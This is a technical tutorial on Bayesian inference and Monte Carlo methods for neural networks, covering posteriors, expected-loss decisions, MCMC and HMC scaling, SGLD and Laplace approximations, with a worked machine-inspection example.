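# Bayesian Inference and Monte Carlo Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Learned Models Used for Decisions

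## From a learned model to a decision: posterior, prediction and expected loss

Bayesian inference assigns each candidate explanation a probability that expresses how plausible it is, and uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities as data arrive. In machine learning, the candidates are different versions of one model. Ordinary training keeps a single version that fits well, whereas Bayesian inference keeps all of them, each with a weight, and the spread of their predictions shows how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data. The exact calculation is infeasible for most modern models, so practitioners approximate it, often with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging over random samples. These methods matter most when someone acts on the prediction. For example, an engineer deciding whether to stop a machine and open it up needs the probability of failure,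 including the part that comes from not knowing the machine well.

### Parameters, likelihood and prior

A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. In a neural network the parameters are mostly weights. The network passes an input through a series of layers, and each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the units before it and applies a non-linear function to the result. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of setting the weights. A computer measures the network's average error on the data, works out how that error changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, training ends with one setting of the weights, and the user predicts with that setting alone.

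The data rarely determine a model's parameters uniquely. Arbel and colleagues cite a result that even a two-layer network can match any outputs on its training sample once it has more parameters than the sample has points. Many parameter settings can therefore fit the same data equally well and still disagree about a new input, and a single training run does not reveal the disagreement. Bayesian inference needs a likelihood and a prior to weigh these settings against each other.

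The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the observed data D. If D consists of n inputs x with their outcomes y, and the outcomes are independent of each other once the inputs and θ are fixed, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each outcome:

p(D | θ) = p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × p(y₂ | x₂, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over the parameters before any data are observed. In a small model it can express real knowledge, such as a plausible range for a failure rate. Nobody has comparable knowledge about one weight among millions, so the common default for networks is to give every weight the same bell curve centred on zero. In *Position*, a paper that argues for sampling methods in deep learning, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) defend this default against the complaint that it is too crude. They cite recent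 networks that perform very well with it and signs that it restrains overfitting in models with more parameters than they need.

### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive distribution

Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The posterior probability of a setting is its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over all settings. The division only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

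Suppose a model has three possible settings, A, B and C, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the likelihoods of the maintenance records under these settings are 0.012, 0.010 and 0.005. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, which add up to 0.010. Dividing by that total gives posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The records make A more plausible and C less so, but they do not rule out B or C.

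A prediction for a new input x then averages over the settings. This average is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The formula averages the predictions from all settings of θ, weighting each by that setting's posterior probability. It assumes that, once θ is known, the old data give no further information about the new outcome. Using only the most probable setting instead of averaging ignores the uncertainty about θ.

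### Why a neural network's posterior has no closed form

With three settings, the total p(D) is a sum of three numbers. With continuous parameters it is an integral, and only special models have a formula for it. The standard example is a linear model with a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior and Gaussian noise. The prior and the likelihood are then both exponentials of a quadratic expression in θ, so their product is too, which makes the posterior Gaussian. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists linear models as the easy case, where exact methods work. Even there, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) explains, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters or of the number of observations, whichever the user chooses. The same thesis notes that the formula fails when the outputs depend non-linearly on the parameters.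 In a neural network, the weights of one layer pass through the non-linear functions of every later layer, so the exponent is no longer quadratic and the integral has no general formula.

Evaluating the posterior on a grid is also impractical when there are many parameters. With ten values for each parameter, a grid needs 100 evaluations for two parameters and 10²⁰ for twenty. Sommer and Rügamer discuss experiments on ResNet-18, an image-classification network of modest size by current standards, which has 11.2 million parameters. Almost all of the grid points would also be wasted, because the regions that dominate the average shrink to a vanishing share of the space as the dimension grows, as *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024), a study of stress predictions in materials, points out. For example, a region that covers half the range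 of each of 100 parameters fills less than one part in 10³⁰ of the whole. In a neural network, exchanging two units in a layer, together with their weights, also leaves every prediction unchanged, so each peak of the posterior has a great many identical copies elsewhere.

Two families of approximation get round the integral. Optimisation methods look for a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, that lies close to the posterior or to one of its peaks. Sampling methods collect draws, parameter settings θ₁, θ₂ and so on, from the posterior itself, and replace the integral with an average over S of them:

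p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_S)]

We can sample from the posterior without knowing p(D), because p(D) is the same for every setting and cancels when we compare two of them. In the example, A is twice as probable as B because 0.006 is twice 0.003, whatever the value of p(D). Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior, requires only such comparisons.

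### Loss, expected loss and the Bayes act

A prediction is not yet a decision. In Henning (2026), *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the example is a 20% chance of rain, which means one thing for a wedding and another for a walk. Decision theory keeps the forecast apart from the stakes. A loss function L(y, a) states what it costs to have taken action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The expected loss of an action is the average of that cost over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its predictive probability:

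expected loss of a = Σ L(y, a) p(y | x, D), summed over the outcomes y

The Bayes act is the action with the lowest expected loss. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) defines it for any distribution over outcomes and any set of actions, so the definition covers both a choice between two buttons and the choice of a dose. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) notes that the Bayes act need not be unique, because two actions can have the same lowest expected loss.

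Suppose an engineer must decide whether to inspect a particular machine. An inspection costs 1 and prevents any failure, and a failure costs 20. If the machine would fail with probability p without an inspection, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 20p, while inspecting it always has a loss of 1. Inspection is therefore the better choice when p is above 0.05. The settings A, B and C give very different failure probabilities for this machine.

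| Setting | Posterior weight | Failure probability | Weight × probability | Expected loss if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 8.00 |
| Posterior average | | | 0.067 | 1.34 |

An engineer who uses only the most probable setting, A, gets a failure probability of 0.02, expects to lose 0.40 by leaving the machine alone, and does not inspect. The posterior predictive probability of failure is 0.067, which gives leaving the machine alone an expected loss of 1.34. An inspection has an expected loss of 1, so the Bayes act is to inspect.

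The difference comes from C. If A is right, inspecting wastes 0.60 on average; if B is right, the two actions cost the same; if C is right, inspecting saves 7.00. Weighting these by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a net saving of 0.34. Under a weighted vote among the settings, the engineer would have left the machine alone, because A has most of the weight and a vote ignores the size of the savings and losses. With the same posterior but a failure cost of 10, the threshold rises to 0.10 and the engineer should leave the machine alone. This change doesn't require redoing the inference, which is the practical appeal of an exact posterior. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) recalls from Bayesian decision theory that an exact posterior is sufficient for the best decision under any loss.

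Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Here it is the doubt about whether A, B or C is right, and more maintenance records could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. It would remain even if the engineer knew that B was right, because a machine with a failure probability of 0.05 may or may not fail.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) stresses that a Bayes act is optimal only under the decision-maker's own beliefs. It can still do badly if those beliefs do not match the world. The figure of 0.067 is only as trustworthy as the steps that produced it, and those steps can go wrong in three separate ways.

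### Three sources of error

The simplest fault is too few draws, or poor ones. Suppose the engineer cannot list the three settings and has to sample them. Ten independent draws will all miss C about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Their average then cannot exceed 0.05, and the engineer has no reason to inspect. More draws reduce this Monte Carlo error, but poor draws are harder to fix. A random walk that starts near A can miss C for as long as anyone is likely to run it, and its output may still look steady.

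More draws do not correct an approximation of the wrong shape. Many methods that need little computation fit one Gaussian around one peak of the posterior and so give too little weight to anything far from that peak. Say such a method gives A, B and C weights of 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. The predictive probability is then 0.034, the expected loss of leaving the machine alone is 0.68, and the engineer does not inspect. A million draws from the approximation would only estimate 0.034 more precisely. The approximation misplaces only a little weight, but it takes that weight from C, the one setting on which the decision depends. If A and B keep their ratio of two to one, inspection is the Bayes act whenever C has a weight above about 0.054. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* describes the general problem that standard approximations aim at the posterior as a whole and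 do not guarantee accuracy in the regions that matter for the decision. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) concludes that an action chosen with an approximate predictive distribution may therefore no longer be the best one.

The model itself can also be wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified if the data came from it under some setting of its parameters, and as misspecified otherwise. Suppose that half of a fleet of machines runs under heavy load and fails with probability 0.10, and the other half runs under light load and fails with probability 0.01. The records include the load, but the model ignores it and uses a single failure rate for all machines. As records accumulate, the posterior concentrates around a rate of 0.055. That is above the threshold, so the engineer inspects every machine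 at a cost of 1 each. Inspecting only the heavily loaded half would cost 0.6 per machine on average (1 for the heavily loaded ones, 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for the lightly loaded ones). The decision is therefore wrong for the lightly loaded half, even though the posterior has almost no spread left and the calculation is exact.

The example follows a general pattern. Jewson reviews results showing that the posterior under a wrong model settles on the parameter values closest to the truth, by a particular measure of closeness, and that more data generally do not correct the error. A poor prior is usually less serious than a wrong model when the number of parameters is fixed and modest, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. When the model is right and the sample is large, a 95% posterior interval contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated datasets, but this no longer holds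 when the model is wrong. Better sampling does not solve the problem. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software library for Bayesian inference, notes that a converged random walk returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model represents reality.

Since the three faults call for different remedies, it matters which of them a given piece of evidence can detect:

- Theory gives the conditions under which an average over draws approaches the exact answer, and how fast. It can also prove that a family of approximations has the wrong shape for a given posterior. It cannot detect a faulty run on a particular dataset.
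- Simulated data come from parameters that the researcher chose, so the right answer is available. *Posterior SBC* (2025) describes one such test, simulation-based calibration, as a check on the inference algorithm and on the code for the model. Poor draws and wrong shapes show up. A mismatch between the model and the real world does not, because the data never came from the real world.
- Long reference runs compare a cheap method with a very long sampling run on the same real data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that inexpensive approximations often differ substantially from such runs. Both sides of the comparison share one model, so a wrong model again escapes.
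- Held-out data, which the model did not see in training, are sensitive to all three errors but do not tell them apart. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) finds the same limit in posterior predictive checks, which compare real data with data simulated from the fitted model: a failure can mean bad inference or a model that could never have produced the data.
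- Scored decisions add up the losses that follow from acting on the predictions. They detect an error of any kind if it changes an action. An estimate of 0.10 in place of 0.067 is a large error, but the engineer inspects either way.
- Systems in use can expose a model that was adequate in the laboratory and became wrong afterwards, when the data it met no longer resembled the data it learned from.

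## Theory of Monte Carlo sampling: its error, its guarantees and its cost

An average over sampled parameter settings is random, because another set of draws would give a slightly different number. This variation depends on the number of draws and how correlated they are. A sampler can also draw from a slightly wrong distribution, and then the average settles on the wrong number no matter how long the sampler runs.

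### Independent draws

In the ideal case, the S draws are independent and come from the posterior itself. Their average then has the exact answer as its expected value, and its typical distance from that answer is the Monte Carlo standard error:

Monte Carlo standard error = σ / √S

Here σ is the posterior standard deviation of the quantity being averaged. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. The textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula from the central limit theorem, which requires σ to be finite.

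The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, which is the main reason to prefer random draws to a grid. With n grid points in d dimensions, the error of the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines, shrinks like n^(−2/d). This is faster than the n^(−1/2) rate of random draws when d is below four, and slower when d is above four. In ten dimensions, a tenfold smaller error takes 100,000 times as many grid points but only 100 times as many draws.

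In the inspection example, the failure probability has a standard deviation of 0.112 across the three settings. Its average is 0.067, which is 0.017 above the threshold, so an estimate that is too low by more than 0.017 reverses the decision. With ten draws, this happens whenever all ten miss C, which is 35% of the time. With 50 draws, C turns up five times on average. If it turns up only once or twice, the estimate is nearly always below the threshold. Overall, the engineer decides wrongly about 13% of the time with 50 draws. With about 170 draws, two standard errors equal 0.017, and the engineer decides wrongly about 2% of the time.

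The number of draws needed therefore depends on the decision as well as on the posterior. As a rule of thumb it is (2σ / gap)², where the gap is the distance from the average to the threshold. With the threshold at 0.10, the gap is 0.033, and about 46 draws are enough. The gap is unknown in advance, but a user can estimate the average and its standard error as the draws come in, and stop once the threshold is several standard errors away.

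Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many draws. Suppose each draw is used to run a simulation that has a 0.001 probability of ending in disaster. The values in the average are then ones and zeros with a standard deviation of about 0.032. A standard error of 0.0001, which is 10% of the answer, takes about 100,000 draws, of which about 100 end in disaster. When the model gives a probability for each setting, averaging those probabilities takes fewer draws than simulating outcomes and counting them. If the engineer simulated a failure or non-failure for each draw and counted the failures, σ would rise from 0.112 to 0.25, and the same precision would take five times as many draws.

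Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed. It draws from a different distribution and corrects for this by weighting each value by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. If the engineer draws A, B and C equally often and applies the weights, the average is still 0.067, but σ falls to 0.038, so about 20 draws give the same accuracy as 170 did before. The method suits problems with few parameters. Fearnhead and colleagues show that the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so that a few draws dominate the average.

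### Markov chains and the accept rule

Independent draws from a neural network's posterior are out of reach, so samplers produce a chain of settings in which each depends on the one before. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the basis of most Markov chain Monte Carlo, repeats three steps from the current setting θ:

1. Propose a new setting θ′ from a proposal distribution q(θ′ | θ), for example by adding Gaussian noise to θ.
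2. Compute the ratio r = [p(D | θ′) p(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(D | θ) p(θ) q(θ′ | θ)].
3. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at θ and record it again.

The q terms correct for proposals that favour one direction, and they cancel when a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed. Suppose the proposal in the example picks either of the other two settings with equal probability. From A, the chain proposes B half of the time and accepts with probability 0.003 / 0.006 = 0.5. From B, it always accepts a move to A. If the chain spends 60% of its time at A and 30% at B, it moves from A to B at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 per step and from B to A at 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. The same balance holds for the other pairs, so a chain that has reached the posterior weights keeps them.

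To converge from an arbitrary start, the chain must also be able to reach every region that has posterior probability, and it must not cycle through the regions with a fixed period. Under these conditions, the average along the chain converges to the exact answer as the chain gets longer.

This guarantee does not include a rate of convergence, but Fearnhead and colleagues derive one for a toy chain on the corners of a nine-sided polygon. At each move, the chain goes one corner clockwise, goes one corner anticlockwise or stays, each with probability 1/3. After four moves it can be at any corner, with a probability of at least 1/81 for each. At least 9/81 = 1/9 of its distribution is therefore already uniform, and at most 8/9 still depends on the start. Every further four moves multiply the part that depends on the start by 8/9 or less, so after 80 moves it is below 10%. No such calculation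 is available for a large network, and Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence there on a realistic computational budget.

The length of the proposed moves largely determines how well a chain explores. Fearnhead and colleagues ran random-walk proposals for 1,000 iterations on a bell curve with standard deviation 1. With moves of scale 0.2, the chain accepted 88% of its proposals but explored slowly. With moves of scale 20, proposals nearly always landed far out in the tails, and the chain accepted 6%. At scale 2 it accepted 49% and explored quickly. The chain with the shortest moves started 20 standard deviations from the center and took about 300 iterations to reach the bulk of the curve. Users discard this early stretch, known as burn-in or warm-up, because it reflects the starting point.

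### Effective sample size and R-hat

Neighbouring settings in a chain resemble each other, both because the moves are short and because every rejection repeats the current setting. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations between values one step apart, two steps apart and so on, then the effective sample size of n draws is

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

Suppose neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, draws two steps apart 0.81, and so on, multiplying by 0.9 at each step. The correlations add up to 9, the denominator is 19, and 1,000 draws give about the same precision as 53 independent ones. In the inspection example, their standard error would be 0.112 / √53 = 0.015, almost as large as the gap of 0.017. Matching the precision of 170 independent draws would take about 3,200 steps. These figures apply to only one quantity at a time, since the correlations of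 a failure probability can differ from those of a parameter in the same chain.

R-hat compares several chains that started from different places. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the variance of all the pooled draws divided by the average variance within a chain. If two long chains each have a variance of 1 but centre on 0 and 2, the pooled variance is 2 and so is the ratio (some definitions take the square root, which gives 1.41). A value near 1 means that pooling the chains adds little spread.

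A traditional R-hat near 1 does not guarantee convergence. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, show that the traditional version fails when a chain has heavy tails or when chains differ in variance. For example, if two chains both centre on 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 3, at least one must be wrong, yet the traditional R-hat misses the problem because the means match. The paper's replacement uses the ranks of the draws. The paper also adds separate efficiency measures for quantiles, which matter when a decision depends on a tail.

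No version of R-hat detects a region that every chain has missed. Suppose the engineer starts four chains near A and none reaches C. All four settle on the same weights, two thirds for A and one third for B, so R-hat is 1. The estimated failure probability is 0.03. With 1,000 effective draws the standard error is about 0.0004, so the threshold of 0.05 appears to be more than 40 standard errors away. The engineer confidently leaves the machine alone, although the right decision under the exact posterior is to inspect it.

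In neural networks, R-hat can also give a false alarm, because two chains may sit at different copies of the same peak, with different weights but identical predictions. In Izmailov and colleagues' image classifiers, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities but very large for some of the weights. Sommer and Rügamer consider diagnostics on the weights uninformative because of such copies. They also distrust diagnostics on the predictions, which can favour chains that merely resemble each other, and they regard a suitable convergence check for networks as an open problem.

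### Moves that follow the gradient

A random walk proposes directions blindly. The gradient of the log posterior gives the direction in which the posterior rises fastest, and, like the accept rule, it does not involve p(D). A Langevin proposal takes a small step uphill and adds noise:

θ′ = θ + (δ/2) × gradient of the log posterior at θ + √δ × standard Gaussian noise

The gradient step is scaled by δ/2 and the noise by √δ so that, as δ shrinks towards zero, the path approaches a continuous random process whose long-run distribution is exactly the posterior. Any practical δ introduces an error, which a Metropolis–Hastings accept step removes. The method can fail where gradients are steep. If the posterior falls off faster than a Gaussian, a step from far out can overshoot the centre and land even further away on the other side, and the chain then rejects nearly every proposal.

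Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes longer moves. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces it to a 1987 paper by Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth that joined MCMC to the simulation of molecules, and his own first statistical application was to neural networks. The method treats θ as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is minus the log posterior. One iteration has three steps:

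1. Draw a random momentum for every parameter from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the particle for L leapfrog steps. Each one changes the momentum by half a step along the gradient, moves the position by a full step along the momentum, and changes the momentum by another half step with the gradient at the new position.
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where the energy H is the height plus half the sum of the squared momenta. Otherwise keep the old position. Discard the momentum either way.

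A frictionless particle conserves its energy, so an exact path would always be accepted. The leapfrog path is approximate, but it is reversible and preserves volume, so the acceptance probability depends only on the change in energy.

Suppose HMC samples a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, starting at position 1 with momentum 0.5 and using steps of 0.5. The initial energy is 1²/2 + 0.5²/2 = 0.625. The first half step lowers the momentum to 0.25, the position moves to 1.125, and the second half step takes the momentum to −0.031. The energy is now 0.633, so a proposal at this point would have an acceptance probability of 99%. After four steps the position is 0.03, almost a whole standard deviation from the start. The energy is 0.594, which is lower than at the start, so the proposal is certain to be accepted. The energy error oscillates along the path instead of accumulating,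 so HMC can travel far and still have its proposals accepted.

The duration of the path must be chosen carefully. For a bell curve of standard deviation σ, an exact path of duration T ends at a point whose correlation with the start is cos(T/σ). A quarter of a cycle gives an independent draw, and a full cycle returns the particle to its starting point. Parameters with different spreads have cycles of different lengths, so a good duration for one may be poor for another. The No-U-Turn Sampler, the default in several statistical packages, sets the duration automatically.

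### Growth with dimension

Samplers rely on local moves because global ones fail in high dimensions. Suppose a chain draws its proposals from a Gaussian that matches the posterior except for being 10% too wide in every direction. By an approximation in Fearnhead and colleagues, the acceptance probability is about 16% with 100 parameters and about one in 80 million with 1,000.

Local moves degrade more slowly, but their steps must still shrink as d grows. The acceptance rule adds up the errors of all d parameters, so each error must be smaller when there are more parameters. How fast the steps must shrink depends on how accurately the proposal follows the posterior.

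| Sampler | Length of one step | Steps to cross the posterior | Best acceptance rate | Growth factor at 11.2 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | d^(−1/2) | d | 23% | 11.2 million |
| Langevin | d^(−1/6) | d^(1/3) | 57% | 224 |
| HMC | d^(−1/4) | d^(1/4) | 65% | 58 |

The first two samplers wander, so covering ten times the distance takes a hundred times as many steps. HMC travels in one direction along its path, so it needs fewer steps than the Langevin sampler even though its steps are shorter. The last column uses the size of ResNet-18 and ignores constant factors. Fearnhead and colleagues checked the random-walk rate in a simulation and found that one independent draw was worth about 70 steps with 50 parameters and about 718 steps with 500 parameters.

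The proofs cover a simple case. *Optimal Tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (Beskos, Pillai and colleagues, 2010) assumes that all parameters are independent and identically distributed under the posterior. The random-walk and Langevin results allow the parameters to have different scales but still require independence, and the Langevin result also needs a smooth posterior and a chain that has already converged. Under the Langevin scaling, a chain that starts near the peak of a Gaussian posterior stops moving as d grows. It needs shorter steps, so the number of steps grows like √d, which for 11.2 million parameters is a factor of about 3,300 instead of 224. This matters for neural networks because chains often start from a trained network. Independence and smoothness are not safe assumptions for a network's weights, so the table is best read as a ranking of the samplers.

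Better proposals can lower the exponents. In *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026) simulate the particle's motion more accurately to construct gradient-based proposals for which the number of steps grows like d^μ, with μ arbitrarily close to zero. Each proposal then takes more computation, and the proof still assumes independent blocks of parameters.

### A pass over all the data at every step

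The log posterior is the log prior plus one term for each observation, so computing its exact gradient takes a pass over the whole dataset, as does the accept step. HMC needs a new gradient at every leapfrog step, and Izmailov and colleagues computed up to 100,000 gradients in one iteration. Ordinary training avoids these full passes by estimating the gradient from a minibatch, a small random part of the data.

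Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) brings the same saving to sampling. At each step, it draws m of the N observations, sums their gradients, multiplies the sum by N/m and uses the result in the Langevin formula in place of the exact gradient. It has no accept step, because that would need the full sum. The estimated gradient is right on average, but its noise adds to the noise already in the formula, so the draws are too spread out. On a Gaussian test problem with 1% of the data per step, Fearnhead and colleagues found that SGLD had the right mean but too large a variance. The gradient noise contributes a variance proportional to δ², against δ for the intended noise, so its effect fades as δ shrinks.

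Smaller steps require more computation, however. The increase can be calculated exactly for N measurements of one quantity with Gaussian noise and a flat prior, with the posterior rescaled to a variance of 1. Langevin sampling with the full data, δ = 0.4 and no accept step has a long-run variance of 1 / (1 − δ/4) = 1.11. If each step uses a tenth of the data, drawn with replacement, the variance becomes (1 + 10δ/4) / (1 − δ/4) = 2.22. Reducing δ to 0.04 restores 1.11, but the correlation between neighbouring draws rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and it takes 99 steps instead of 9 to get the equivalent of one independent draw. Each step takes a tenth of the computation, but the chain needs eleven times as many steps, so the minibatch saves no computation.

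Pillai, Smith and Zaman (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove a general result of this kind for exponential families, a class of classical statistical models. They compare two SGLD chains that give slightly different weights to the same data points. The two posteriors are clearly different, but until the chains have processed about as many data points as the dataset holds, their random minibatches are so alike that both chains produce nearly the same draws. Those draws cannot be accurate for both posteriors. One chain may be accurate by luck, but its user has no way of knowing. In much longer runs, SGLD is not much more efficient than the same algorithm using all the data at every step.

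One remedy is to make a full pass over the data at the start. The user finds a peak of the posterior, stores the gradient of every observation there, and afterwards uses minibatches only to estimate how the current gradient differs from the one at the peak. Fearnhead and colleagues report theory in which this correction, a control variate, makes the computation per effective draw independent of N, apart from the preparation. The correction works while the chain stays close to the peak, but far away the corrected estimate can be noisier than the plain one. The chain does stay close when there are few parameters and a great deal of data, because the posterior is then narrow, but it may not in a network with more weights than observations.

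Minibatches work even less well with HMC. Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, points out that a minibatch defines a different surface from the full data, so the particle follows the wrong path even if the leapfrog steps are tiny. In his Gaussian test, which split 500 observations into batches of 20, full-data HMC stayed accurate as the dimension grew, while minibatch HMC quickly lost accuracy with the same amount of computation. Changing the minibatch at every leapfrog step helps somewhat, but the errors are guaranteed to cancel only if the path uses every batch equally often, which removes the reduction in computation. Minibatches can still work when the data are so redundant that any batch resembles the whole. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) proposes a compromise that alternates between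 choosing a subset and running HMC on it, using the same subset for the path and the accept step.

### The argument over the accept step

Some samplers drop the accept-reject step even when they use the full gradient, because keeping the acceptance rate high in high dimensions requires small step sizes and therefore more computation. Izmailov and colleagues measured an average acceptance probability on an image classifier of 72% at a step size of 0.00001, 22% at 0.0001 and 12.5% at 0.0005. A path of the same length takes ten times as much computation when the step is ten times smaller.

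The traditional argument for keeping the accept step is that it guards against bias for modest extra computation. Langevin sampling has to compute the gradient anyway, so dropping the step saves only about half the computation in each iteration. Fearnhead and colleagues compared the two versions on a two-parameter Gaussian posterior with 1,000 and 10,000 observations. The unadjusted version was more accurate when computation was limited, and the adjusted version was more accurate with moderate or large amounts. In *Metropolis Adjusted Microcanonical Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Robnik, Cohn-Gordon and Seljak (2025) studied a recent relative of HMC that keeps the particle's speed constant. The sampler worked well without an accept step, but its bias was hard to control in general, so they derived one. Even with the accept step, the sampler ran two to seven times faster than the No-U-Turn Sampler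 on their benchmarks.

Newer theory favours the unadjusted samplers under some conditions. *Delocalization of Bias in Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Underdamped Langevin* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds the bias in the distribution of a few parameters, rather than in the joint distribution of all d of them. The bound is proportional to the step size and, when interactions between parameters are weak, to √log(2d). Going from 100 parameters to 11.2 million raises √log(2d) by only about 80%, whereas an accept step would force the step size down as d grows. The proof requires a posterior with a single peak, whose log density curves downwards everywhere, and parameters that interact weakly or with only a few others. The result is encouraging for neural networks but does not cover them, because their posteriors have more than one peak and their predictions depend on all the weights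 at once.

Sommer and Rügamer answer the traditional view on practical grounds. They argue that in networks with millions of weights, an accept step leads to very low acceptance rates and therefore few useful draws. With a sufficiently small step size, a poor starting point and too few draws usually cause more error than the missing accept step. The one-parameter example above shows a similar pattern. Without an accept step and with δ = 0.4, the estimated variance is 11% too high in the long run. The Monte Carlo error of that estimate is about 30% after 100 steps, 10% after 1,000 and 1% after 100,000. The accept step would therefore remove the smaller of the two errors in runs of up to about a thousand steps.

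The bias from ignoring the accept step depends on the step size. When Izmailov and colleagues ignored that step, the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions barely changed between the smallest step size (−0.331) and one ten times larger (−0.341), but it dropped to −0.895 at fifty times the smallest. Tuning for speed favours larger steps, so it can lead to severe bias. The change in energy along each path gives some warning, as does a second run with a smaller step.

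An accept step would not fix a bad starting point either. The engineer's four chains near A could satisfy the accept rule at every move and still never reach C. Sommer and Rügamer therefore focus on running many parallel chains, each starting from a separately trained network, and cite work in which adding chains made the results less sensitive to errors in any one chain.

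## Theory of the cheaper approximations to the posterior

A sampler must compute more gradients for each new draw, so most people who want uncertainty estimates from a large network use approximations that need less computation, such as a Gaussian around the trained weights or a handful of separately trained networks. The main error of these methods is in the shape of the distribution they produce, and we need theory to describe that error and determine when it matters.

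The table sets out what each method requires, where S is the number of draws and M the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Training | Storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, last layer only | Ordinary training, then about one pass over the data | The network and one matrix | One pass through the network |
| Laplace, all layers, linearised | Ordinary training, then about one pass over the data | The network and two small matrices per layer | One pass and a gradient for each output |
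| Mean-field variational inference | Training with twice as many parameters and noisier gradients | Two numbers per weight | S passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary training with dropout | One network | S passes |
| Deep ensemble | M ordinary training runs | M networks | M passes |
| Amortised inference | Many simulated datasets and a network trained on them | The inference network | A run of the inference network for each new dataset |

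### The Laplace approximation on a small problem

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Arbel and colleagues credit MacKay's work of 1992 with the first extensive study of it for neural networks. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, present it as a way to add uncertainty to a network that someone has already trained:

1. Train the network as usual, with a penalty on large weights. Under a Gaussian prior, the loss is then minus the log posterior up to a constant, so training looks for a peak θ*.
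2. Compute the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss at θ*, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. Take the Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹ as the posterior. Directions of sharp curvature get a small variance.
4. Average the predictions over this Gaussian, by sampling or by formula.

The method assumes that the log posterior is close to quadratic wherever the posterior has appreciable mass, and that no other peak contains much of it. Both assumptions can fail even with one parameter. Suppose a component has failed once in 20 trials and the prior on its failure rate θ is uniform. The log posterior is log θ + 19 log(1 − θ) plus a constant. It peaks at 0.05, where the curvature is 421, so the Gaussian approximation has a standard deviation of 1/√421 = 0.049. The exact posterior has a long tail towards high rates, which the symmetric Gaussian cannot reproduce.

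| Distribution for the failure rate | Mean | Probability above 0.1 | Probability below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.091 | 36% | 0 |
| Laplace in the rate | 0.050 | 15% | 15% |
| Laplace in the rate, with skew correction | 0.095 | 37% | −7% |
| Laplace in the log-odds | 0.109 | 44% | 0 |

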